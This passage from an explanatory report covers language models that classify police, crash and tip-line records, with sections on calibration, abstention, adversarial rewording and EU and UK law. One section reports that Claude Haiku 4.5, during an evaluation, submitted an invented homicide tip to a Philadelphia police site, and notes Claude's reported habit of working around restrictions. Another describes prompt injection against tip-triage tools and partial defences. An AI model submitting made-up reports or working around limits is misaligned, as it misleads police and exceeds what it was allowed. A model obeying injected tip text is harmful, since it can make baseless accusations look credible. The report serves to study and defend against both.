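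Ogbonna and colleagues call human checking "a fragile safeguard" because people under pressure tend to accept a computer's output. About seven in ten of the UK model's homelessness flags were wrong, so an officer who accepted them all would wrongly record about 200 logs as involving homelessness.

Relins and Birks argue that human review and correction will remain necessary, because they saw the same tendency to flag too much in several models and with different prompts. But all of those models date from 2024, and the researchers tested only one set-up on the UK logs. A current model of the same size might do better, for example by not mistaking a hotel stay for homelessness. A force would have to review a sample of its own logs to find out.

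## Crash reports and models allowed to abstain

The UK researchers treated disagreement between repeated runs as a sign of uncertainty. Another approach is to have the model return a probability with each label, keep the labels whose probability is above a threshold, and send the remaining texts to a person.

Police crash reports are a useful test of this kind of abstention. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) count about 560,000 usable narratives a year in Texas alone. Like the writers of the UK logs, the officers who write them have no reason to disguise anything. The reports also have coded fields, such as collision type, that researchers can compare with a model's labels.

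### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Coverage is the share of texts that a model labels, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those texts. Suppose a model labels all of 1,000 narratives and gets 90% right, making 100 errors. If it instead labels only the 800 it is most confident about and leaves the other 200 for people to read, its coverage is 80%. With a selective accuracy of 97%, it makes 24 errors.

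The model would have made 76 errors on those 200. If the readers are right 95% of the time, they make 10, which brings the total to 34 with the model's 24 errors on the other narratives. Reading 200 narratives chosen at random would only have cut the total from 100 to about 90. Abstention therefore works only if the model's low-confidence answers are the ones most likely to be wrong.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers with similar probabilities and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

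calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average probability − share correct|

An uncalibrated model can still rank its answers well from least to most certain. But a confidence threshold of 0.9 is then a poor guide to the error rate, so someone has to find a suitable threshold by testing the model on labelled texts.

Overall calibration figures can hide large errors. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested Laya, a small encoder that returns a probability for each option, on 1,065 synthetic texts such as support tickets. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 95% but its accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options it was slightly underconfident, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Correcting each group of questions separately raised the share of texts Laya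 could label at a target error rate of 10% from 7% to 46%. A police force with a long list of crime types should check calibration on that list rather than rely on an average that includes easier questions.

### Six models on fatal crashes in Arkansas

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, July 2026) compared six models' answers with the official records of 4,194 fatal crashes. The models had to fill in six fields: the type of collision, whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, the type of intersection, whether the crash was related to a work zone, the road surface and the light conditions. Their instructions were to rely on what the crash narrative stated or strongly supported, and otherwise to return a code for "unknown".

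| Model | Coverage | Agreement with official codes when it gave a label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.6% | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.4% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.1% | 89.8% |

Every model abstained on more than half of the values. Claude Fable 5 gave values for fewer than two of the six fields per crash on average. On light conditions, all six models abstained for 99.5% of the crashes. The narratives average only 35 words, and an officer who has ticked a box for daylight probably sees little reason to mention it again.

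Abstaining more did not always make the remaining labels better. Gemini abstained the most but agreed with the official codes less often than Opus or Fable. The models also labeled different values, so the last column does not rank them on the same set.

The models score very poorly if abstentions count as errors. GPT-5.5 High matched 38.5% of the official codes, compared with 57.1% for a crude keyword program and 76.5% for a program that always chose the most common code for each field. Under this scoring, abstentions are almost always marked wrong because the official records almost never contain "unknown". On the two fields that narratives usually describe, GPT-5.5 High did better than always choosing the most common code, with 97.5% against 87.1% on pedestrians and cyclists and 78.8% against 54.5% on the type of collision. A single average over all six fields would be a poor basis for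 deciding whether to use it.

Receiving a whole year of narratives at once, about 500 on average, may have hurt the models' performance. Bharati and colleagues ran each model only once on each year, so they could not measure how much the answers varied between runs.

### Turning Texas narratives into probabilities

In a September 2026 study, Rafe and Das used Jev, the model that outputs decisions instead of prose, to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives, such as whether a driver was using a phone. This cost about $30. Three people then labelled 400 narratives without seeing Jev's answers or the official codes, giving 2,416 usable judgments on 16 yes-or-no questions.

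Jev's F1 was 0.91, but its probabilities were too high, averaging 4.8% when the true share of "yes" answers was 2.7%. This is partly because Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero. If 1,000 narratives each get a probability of 0.01 that somebody was pregnant, the probabilities add up to 10 pregnancies even if there were none.

Rafe and Das corrected this with Platt scaling, which converts each probability *p* into a new one:

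corrected probability = σ(*a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Changing *a* moves the probabilities up or down, and changing *b* makes them more or less extreme. Rafe and Das fitted *a* and *b* on half of the labelled narratives and tested them on the other half. The calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.007.

They also compared Jev with two general models on the same judgments:

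| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.003 |

Claude was the most accurate model but the worst calibrated, while GPT-5.6 was the least accurate but the best calibrated. Choosing a more accurate model therefore does not guarantee better probabilities. A calibration error of 0.023 is large when only 2.7% of the answers are "yes". The errors look small because most answers are an easy "no".

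Selective accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, is misleading for rare events such as wrong-way driving, which about 1% of the narratives describe. Rafe and Das instead calculated the share of flagged narratives that a person must read for at least 90% of the flags accepted without reading to be correct. That share was only 0.8% for all the questions combined, but 72% for wrong-way driving and 64% for unworn seat belts.

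This measure counts false alarms but not misses. According to it, flags for vehicle defects needed no review, even though Jev missed 46% of the narratives that mentioned a defect.

### Small local models in Kentucky

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models*, looked for secondary crashes, which are caused by an earlier crash, such as when a driver runs into the queue behind it. Four analysts had read 16,656 narratives from 2015 to 2022 and confirmed 3,803 secondary crashes. The researchers fine-tuned small encoders on the narratives up to 2021 and tested them on 1,771 from 2022. They also prompted larger open models. Everything ran on one workstation, so no personal records had to leave it.

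| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time for 1,771 narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 8 seconds |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 139 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, prompted | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 723 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 80 minutes |
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.1 seconds |

At these speeds, RoBERTa would need about 11 minutes to label a year's crashes in Kentucky, about 150,000, and Llama would need more than eight days. Training RoBERTa took only 13 minutes, but it relied on nearly 15,000 narratives that people had already labelled. The prompted models needed no training examples, and newer ones might close the gap in accuracy.

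Zhang and Chen drew the test narratives from a pool they had filtered to keep only crashes close to another one in place and time, and only narratives with words such as "accident" or "wreck". Secondary crashes are presumably much rarer among all crashes than in this pool, so precision would be lower without the filter.

The prompted models could not abstain. They were instructed to answer "no" with a probability near 0.5 if a narrative was ambiguous. A program that stored only the answer would lose the indication of ambiguity. Zhang and Chen suggest running several models and sending narratives to a person when the models disagree, but they did not test this.

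### When the official code is wrong

Official codes are a convenient standard for judging classifiers, but they are sometimes unreliable. Zhang and Chen cite an earlier finding that only 8% to 13% of the Kentucky crashes coded as "secondary" in 2015–2017 were actually secondary crashes. The form has a field for a "secondary collision", which many officers took to mean a second impact within the same crash. Even a perfect classifier's labels would have differed from about nine in ten of those codes.

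In Texas, Jev's agreement on drug involvement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.96 with the human labels but only 0.48 with the official codes. The codes often omit details the officer wrote in the narrative. The codes attribute 732 injury and fatal crashes a year to phone use, and Rafe and Das estimate that the narratives add another 1,334.

But when the model and the official code disagree, the code isn't always wrong. When Jev flagged something that the codes did not record, the human labels confirmed it 59% of the time. The figure was 90% for phone use and 15% for seat belts. Before using a model to correct a database, a police force would need to measure this rate separately for each field.

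The human labels are also limited because they are based on the written narrative, which may differ from what happened on the road. In Arkansas, the same officer may have written the narrative and filled in the codes, so a mistake could appear in both. Agreement with the codes may therefore overstate the models' accuracy in some cases and understate it in others.

### Confident errors on text written to look ordinary

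A threshold can keep working despite ordinary changes in text that isn't meant to deceive. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes a classifier whose threshold was set using one hospital's records. Its recall stayed between 80% and 85% at that hospital, at two others and in later years.

Triage staff do not write their notes to get past a classifier, but somebody who disguises a scam wants the model to be confident that it is harmless. Abstention does nothing about confident errors. Suppose the 1,000 texts in the earlier example were messages, and a fraudster adds 50 scams that the model confidently labels "harmless". None of them reaches the people reading the 200 uncertain messages. Selective accuracy falls only from 97% to 91% (776 of 850), even though the model has missed all 50 scams.

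Thresholds with a statistical guarantee do not solve this. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried a series of thresholds on labelled texts, from strict to lenient, and chose the last one for which they could be 90% confident that at most 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. The guarantee covers new texts of the same kind. They then tested two small Qwen models on nine kinds of changed material, including new subjects and reworded options, with three training runs each.

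When the threshold used only the probability of the top label, the smaller model exceeded the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests and the larger one in 5. A score that combined several signs of uncertainty reduced these counts to 5 and 3. On two of the new tasks, even the 5% of answers that the smaller model was most confident about were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so raising the threshold could do little to make its answers safe.

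Saeed and colleagues also removed the right option from some lists, leaving only wrong answers. Their full system abstained on only about 40% of these items. A police classifier could face the same problem with a new type of fraud missing from its list of labels.

Guaranteeing an error rate also reduces the share of texts a model labels. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that, with a guaranteed error rate of 5%, Jev labelled only 53% of the requests in a test of sorting users' intentions. A person or a stronger model would need to label the other 47%.

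When Khan and Misri added typing errors, changed capitals or cut texts short, a correction fitted on clean text kept only 63% of its benefit in the worst case. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) deliberately changed questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning. These attacks cut models' average stated confidence by up to 30%. Lower confidence would at least send more texts to people, but the attacks also changed many of the answers. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried did not help or made matters worse.

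The choice of harmless examples, which mattered in the scam tests, also affects calibration. *SkillScreen* (2026), a classifier for malicious add-ons to AI agents, was well calibrated only when the harmless examples used for tuning came from the same sources as those used for testing.

An explicit "unknown" label can help with new threats. *VX-One* (2026), which sorts security threats using network and malware data instead of text, compares systems with and without this label. The system without it assigned 85% of a mutated family of threats to the wrong category, while the system with it abstained on that family. The system with the label scored 11 points lower on macro-F1, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have chosen the one that misclassified most of the family.

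Tests of such safeguards need to include attackers who know how the safeguards work. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors stopped fixed attacks but failed once the attacker took the detector into account. A police force therefore needs to test whether reworded messages can get past the threshold, and report how many the model confidently mislabels.

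Random checks of messages labelled "harmless", also needed in the earlier fraud example, need not be large. If 1% of those messages are scams, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, though the person checking may need more than the text to recognise it.

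## Public tip lines and text that anyone can submit

A tip line accepts text from anyone, and many forms don't require a name. A tip may come from a witness, a neighbour with a grudge, someone who has confused two people, or a computer program. Police officers and triage nurses, by contrast, are known to their employers and write about people they have dealt with.

Fraudsters want a classifier to label their messages harmless, but a malicious tipster usually wants an invented report to be ranked as urgent, which can send armed officers to an innocent person's door. Tip-line operators have to guard against these deliberate false positives and also against accidental false negatives, where a model wrongly ranks a tip as unimportant. Those tips will more often come from honest people, such as a frightened witness who writes in a second language or quotes a threat in slang.

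### Immigration tips in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model on tips from its web form since 2 May 2025. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lists the tool as *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* in its public inventory of AI systems. The model adds a short summary to each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list of case types. Analysts see the summary before they read the details, and DHS expects the categories to help them find urgent tips sooner.

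The summary is in English, whatever language the tipster used. For a tip in another language, analysts can press a button to translate the tipster's fuller account.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied the tool. It runs on commercial models with no additional training on the agency's data, FedScoop also reported. A month after the tool went live, DHS gave the tip line more staff and money in response to an attack in Boulder, Colorado, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*.

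A wrong category can delay an urgent tip, but an analyst who opens the tip can correct the category. A wrong summary may be harder to catch, because it shapes what the analyst expects to find. The risk is greatest for tips in languages the analyst can't read, because software produces both the summary and the translation. A fluent mistranslation of slang, like the ones de Kock and colleagues found, would look normal to the analyst.

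DHS classes the tool as "not high-impact", and its entry gives no error rates or test results. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that federal policy reserves the high-impact label for systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Only high-impact systems need testing before deployment, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

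The label is defensible if analysts read every tip promptly and treat the category as a suggestion, but much less defensible if tips outside the urgent categories wait for days, because the model's recommendation then determines which reports get a timely response. The entry doesn't include waiting times for these tips.

### How the FBI ranks tips

The FBI has ranked tips with software for longer than ICE has. An archived Department of Justice inventory describes an algorithm in the bureau's Threat Intake Processing System that scores tips and puts the highest-scoring ones first for human review. According to FedScoop, the tool dates from 2019 and also screens social media posts directed to the FBI.

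Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's Cyber Division told FedScoop that the bureau also uses language-processing models to check synopses of calls and online tips for anything staff missed. Another FBI official told MeriTalk, a government technology publication, that AI flags tips that staff seem to have handled differently from similar ones.

These second checks are safer than ranking because a person has already read the tip, so a mistake by the model usually wastes a second look at worst. A model that ranks unread tips can delay the first look. The FBI official told MeriTalk that a human still assesses every tip, so a low score should mean that someone reads the tip later, not that it goes unread.

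None of these descriptions shows that the older scoring tool is a large language model, but the newer tools probably include one. In May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel wrote that AI transcribes calls, drafts a summary of each threat and compares it with other open cases, and that every tip receives a "lead value" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*). Language models are often used to draft summaries, but the older algorithm could still produce the lead value.

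Patel also said that the process had helped to stop a mass shooting at a school in North Carolina. Even if it did, one success is weak evidence about the error rate, because a tool that ranked half of all tips as urgent would also catch some real threats.

Little public information is available about testing. Internal documents covered by FedScoop refer to mistakes the scoring system can make, and show that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, was involved. The Department of Justice says on its inventory page that details of how it reduces risks "will be forthcoming". FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the FBI had not finished its required impact assessments. It also quoted Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who said it was extremely difficult to tell how good the systems are or who stress-tests them.

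The inventory may also be well out of date. It lists 50 uses of AI at the FBI for 2025, but the bureau's top AI official put the number of approved uses at 139 in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

Neither DHS nor the FBI appears to have published a test of how its tip tools' rankings change when somebody rewords a tip, translates it, or fills it with invented detail. The agencies may have run such tests privately, and they have a reason to keep the details secret, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. They could still publish overall error rates without much risk.

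### A false homicide tip written by Claude

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

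Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. The model reached a page about a homicide, found the tip form and treated filling it in as an example task.

In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

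The website's records show that the tip never reached homicide investigators because it was marked as spam. Police did not explain why it was marked as spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The empty contact fields could have been the reason. If so, the same rule might discard tips from real witnesses who are afraid to give their names. Filtering out this tip was a good outcome, but it is not evidence that the site can recognise machine-written tips.

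Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, nine days later, while a note in the company's report gives the date as 8 October. Most of the delay therefore came from Anthropic not noticing what its model had done. The police found the tip in their records only after the company told them about it.

The police department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Bot Mutiny reports that the department found no sign of a breach but objected to an AI system presenting made-up information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide.

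Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company judged that this and the other cases in the report had "minimal real-world impact". It thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and says new tools blocked all the reported behaviours in its tests.

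Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the false tip very well, because the model met no obstacle on the police website and the company's list of banned actions didn't cover submitting a tip.

Tip line staff can't rely on working out a writer's motives, because this writer apparently had none that would look suspicious. They also can't count on learning about such tips later. This one came to light because a company reviewed its own records, which someone running a model on a home computer is unlikely to do. Nobody knows how many other machine-written tips police have received.

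Comparing a tip with the information already on the public page is a useful check. The Philadelphia tip added no facts an investigator could use, and it referred to a description that didn't exist. A language model with access to the page could probably spot both problems. But many honest tips are also vague, and a malicious writer can easily invent specific details, so the check is better for deciding which tips to read first than for deciding which to delete.

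### Instructions inside the evidence

Tip lines are also exposed to prompt injection, because anyone can add text to the prompt that contains the agency's instructions. People can usually tell their employer's orders from orders quoted in a letter by where they come from, but a language model has to infer the difference from text that a tipster partly controls.

A submitter could use an injection to try to change the category, the summary or both. A model that must pick from a fixed list, like ICE's, can still pick the wrong category. The summary is more exposed because the model writes it freely. A successful injection could make a baseless accusation sound well supported, and the analyst would read that version first.

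A tool that resists disguised text may still be vulnerable to injection. More than half of Lan and colleagues' injection attempts succeeded against a small model. This result comes from one model on a general benchmark, so the rate for a tip tool could be much lower or higher.

The simplest defence is to separate data from instructions. A program can put markers around the tip and tell the model to treat everything between them as evidence. This helps if the model has learned to use the markers, but they are only more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat them as a boundary. Developers can go further and train a model to follow instructions only from a designated part of the prompt, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in a tip but doesn't rule it out.

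Another option is to screen tips for embedded instructions before they reach the model. This is difficult because tips often quote orders. A witness might copy out a gang's message telling somebody to keep quiet or hand over money, and a crude detector could mistake it for an attack and discard the tip.

A fine-tuned encoder avoids much of the problem of instructions in submitted text because it was never trained to follow them. It processes an instruction to choose "urgent" like any other text. The words in that instruction can still affect the result, as in any adversarial rewording. An encoder also can't write summaries.

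None of these defences is certain to work, and a tip form lets an attacker try repeatedly. If a defence stops 95% of injections and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. However, the form doesn't show the attacker how the model ranked the tip, so refining an attack is harder than in the phishing tests by Tan and colleagues, where the attacking model learned from each agent's response.

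It is therefore safer to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. A successful injection can waste an analyst's time if the model only suggests an order for reading tips, but it could get somebody hurt if the model can close tips or send officers out.

An agency could measure the risk by running each tip through its own tool twice, with and without an inserted instruction, and counting how often the answer changes to the one the instruction specified.

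### Volume, delay and flooding

The case for automated triage is strong because tips otherwise often wait in a long queue. The FBI's public line receives 4,000 to 5,000 calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk. Paul Abbate, then the bureau's deputy director, told MeriTalk that the line had received more than 7,000 on a record day and that there were only so many people to deal with them. If staff read tips in the order they arrive, a warning about a shooting that afternoon may sit behind hundreds of complaints about nuisance calls.

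A rough calculation shows how much ranking can help and what a flood of false tips would do to it. Suppose 4,500 tips are waiting, ten of them about an immediate threat, and staff read 200 an hour. Reading them all would take 22.5 hours. If a model flags nine of the ten threats and 5% of the other tips, staff can read those roughly 234 tips first, in about 70 minutes. If an attacker then adds 2,000 machine-written tips and the model flags 1,600 of them, reading the flagged tips would take about nine hours. Apart from the 4,500 waiting tips, the figures assumed here are invented.

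| | Longest wait for a flagged threat | Longest wait for the missed threat |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival | 22.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Ranked by the model | 1.2 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Read in order, with the flood | 32.5 hours | 32.5 hours |
| Ranked, with the flood | 9.2 hours | 32.5 hours |

During the flood, ranking still works better than reading tips in order, but the flagged threats may wait almost eight times as long as before. The missed threat is worse off than the table shows, because ranking always puts it behind every flagged tip, including the attacker's. Without ranking, it could have been anywhere in the queue, with an average wait of about 11 hours, or 16 with the flood.

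Flooding a tip line used to take many people or a template that software could easily recognise. A language model can word each tip differently, which makes simple duplicate checks much less useful. The varied wording also creates a problem for tools that compare tips, as the FBI's does. Ten differently worded accusations against one person might look like ten independent witnesses when one program wrote them all. Analysts would need some evidence that the tips have separate sources before treating their agreement as corroboration.

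Limiting how many tips one connection can send would slow a simple flood, though an attacker can spread submissions over many connections. Requiring a verified name would be more effective, but it would lose witnesses who will only write anonymously, and for a murder tip line that loss probably outweighs the benefit.

As with fraud messages, people should also regularly read a random sample of the tips that the software ranks lowest or marks as spam.

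## Laws and police rules for models that read sensitive records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, will soon require suppliers of some police systems to protect those systems against text written to cause mistakes. Most other rules on police data cover who may see a record and who makes the decision, rather than whether a model reads the record correctly.

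### Which police systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists most of them by purpose, and its law-enforcement entries cover systems for:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- detecting lies
- judging how reliable evidence is
- assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

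Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. A separate entry covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters or ambulances.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They are not strictly binding but will probably influence regulators, according to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The table draws on the draft and on the Commission's online examples for police.

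| What the system does | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Grades the danger to a domestic-violence victim from statements and police reports | High-risk |
| Flags social media users as possible extremists from their language and contacts | High-risk |
| Scores how likely a person is to be trafficked | High-risk |
| Judges whether an informant or witness is credible | High-risk |
| Flags sex-industry advertisements that may involve trafficking | Outside the entry on evidence |
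| Sorts documents without affecting judgments of their reliability | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Transcribes emergency calls without classifying them | Outside the entry on emergency calls |

Whether the Act's main duties apply depends largely on whether the system assesses a person. Zhou and colleagues' classifier flags job advertisements, so the duties may not apply to it, even though a false alarm could send police to a legitimate massage business. They probably do not apply to a filter that labels messages as fraud either. The legal duty to resist disguise may therefore not cover scam filters, although researchers have tested disguise extensively on scam messages.

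Tip-line software is harder to classify. A tool that judges a tipster's credibility is high-risk, but the classification of one that judges only urgency may depend on whether a tip counts as an emergency call. The Commission interprets that term using EU telecoms law, which covers messages as well as calls if the sender is seeking emergency help. A warning about a shooting that afternoon might qualify, but a tip about an old murder would not.

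A supplier can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A system does not qualify just because an officer checks its output. Splitting it into modules that look harmless separately does not help either, because the Commission would assess the modules together.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. If police and an intelligence agency share a high-risk system, its supplier must comply, but the agency has none of the duties the Act places on users. This gap is large because intelligence agencies also have to read coded and disguised posts.

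The Commission defends the short list as a way to avoid burdening the many systems that pose little risk. That is reasonable for software that schedules patrols, but less so for a scam filter, because people can lose their savings when it misses a scam.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, which probably include the shorthand in a control-room log. They must also resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their output. Where appropriate, safeguards must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover adversarial rewording, disguised characters and prompt injection.

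Whether the article would have caught the failures found in testing depends heavily on what the supplier chooses to measure:

| Failure | Would Article 15 catch it? |
|---|---|
| Disguised characters make a model lose half its correct decisions | Only if the supplier tests disguised text |
| An instruction inside a tip changes the tip's category | Only if the system is high-risk and the supplier tests for injection |
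| A model refuses to label violent reports | Not if the supplier leaves refusals out of its accuracy figure |
| Most of a model's homelessness flags are wrong | Probably, if the supplier reports precision |
| A reworded scam gets past a fraud filter | Probably not, because the filter may not be high-risk |

The article sets no minimum score and names no test. Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy and the measure they used, but that figure may not show how well the system handles disguised text. The suppliers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Intern-S1-Pro, for example, could truthfully declare almost the same accuracy on ordinary posts, despite the wide gap between the two models on disguised posts in SinoGlyphBench.

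*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines legal shortcomings in these provisions and the difficulty of applying them in light of machine-learning research. The usual reply to complaints about vagueness is that no single pass mark could suit both a lie detector and a system for sorting emergency calls. The Act therefore leaves the details to technical standards, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of the law, but the approach can't work until the overdue standards exist.

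The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded that a system can comply if safeguards outside the model reduce the risk from hostile text enough. This partly answers another objection, that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to such text. On a tip line, one safeguard would be to prevent the model from closing tips. The centre also warned that some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques may be unable to comply at all.

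### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the start of duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

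Systems already in use by December 2027 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that started using a tool in January 2027 could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before these duties applied.

The missing standards justify some delay, because suppliers can't follow technical methods that nobody has agreed on. They are a weaker reason to postpone the duty to declare an accuracy figure, because any supplier that has tested its product could declare one now.

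### Sensitive data and automated decisions

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, allows police to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. This covers data that reveals matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, along with genetic, biometric and health data.

In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied that test to a Bulgarian law that let police collect biometric and genetic data from everyone accused of certain offences without first checking whether they needed it. As eucrim reports, the court ruled that such a law must ensure that police process the data only when strictly necessary. By the same reasoning, a police force might struggle to justify sending whole abuse reports to an outside company if the model could work as well without the names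 and medical details.

Article 11 of the directive, *Automated individual decision-making*, applies to decisions made solely by automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Such decisions are allowed only if the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

This rule could apply even to a model that only suggests labels. If officers read only the reports that the model marks as urgent, its label is the only assessment of every other report. A victim may then get no visit because of that label, however carefully officers review the urgent reports. A court could reasonably treat that as an automated decision.

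A right to human intervention is also of little use to people who don't know that a model assessed them. The AI Act generally requires users of high-risk systems to tell the people affected, but for police it defers to the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets police withhold information to protect an investigation. The *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, lists errors and opacity among the problems with police data processing. It argues that expanding surveillance powers raise doubts about whether EU data protection is adequate.

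The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make it easier to test for bias. Suppliers and users may process sensitive data for this purpose if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and must not give other parties access to it. The last condition appears to rule out sending real victims' ethnicity to a model company for a bias test. Altered copies of anonymised reports, like those Relins and colleagues made from the Boston narratives, can answer some of the same questions without such data.

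### England and Wales

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 put the directive's main rules into British law, including the "strictly necessary" test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions but kept tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data. Domestic-abuse reports contain a lot of sensitive data, so the change makes little difference to decisions based on them.

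The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, published a *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* in 2023. Calder and colleagues describe it as high-level guidance and see a gap on specific risks to criminal cases. Their March 2026 study traces how a language model's errors could make a case wrongly go ahead or wrongly stop.

Some of their examples are real. In a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool for drafting witness statements added that a woman was of average height and had brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. In another case, West Midlands Police used intelligence that included a false result from Microsoft's Copilot when fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were banned from a match. The chief constable said the force had believed the result came from a Google search. Human review did not catch the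 error in time, and reviewers who thought they were checking a search result could not have known to be wary of a language model.

Other examples show how the problems found in testing could affect a prosecution:

- A model's safeguards might remove swearing from a statement, even though the exact words could help to prove an offence.
- A prompt injection might change which details an automatic redaction tool removes.
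- A leak of sensitive records might lead a judge to exclude evidence because using it would make the trial unfair.
- A force that did not record the model's version and settings might be unable to show how it produced a result.

One of the 15 tasks in the study is answering a domestic-abuse risk questionnaire from an interview. Calder and colleagues warn that a model might change the score or the emphasis according to an offender's protected characteristics, such as race or sex.

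They found no consensus on how to test language models for policing. They consider text generation especially hard to test because there is no single correct summary, whereas classifications can be compared with a "ground truth". But human labellers can disagree on the right classification, as they did on the Boston narratives, so testing classification is harder than this comparison implies.

Calder and colleagues expect codes of practice to address most of the engineering problems, such as unrecorded versions, but they expect some omissions and inaccuracies to remain.

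### United States

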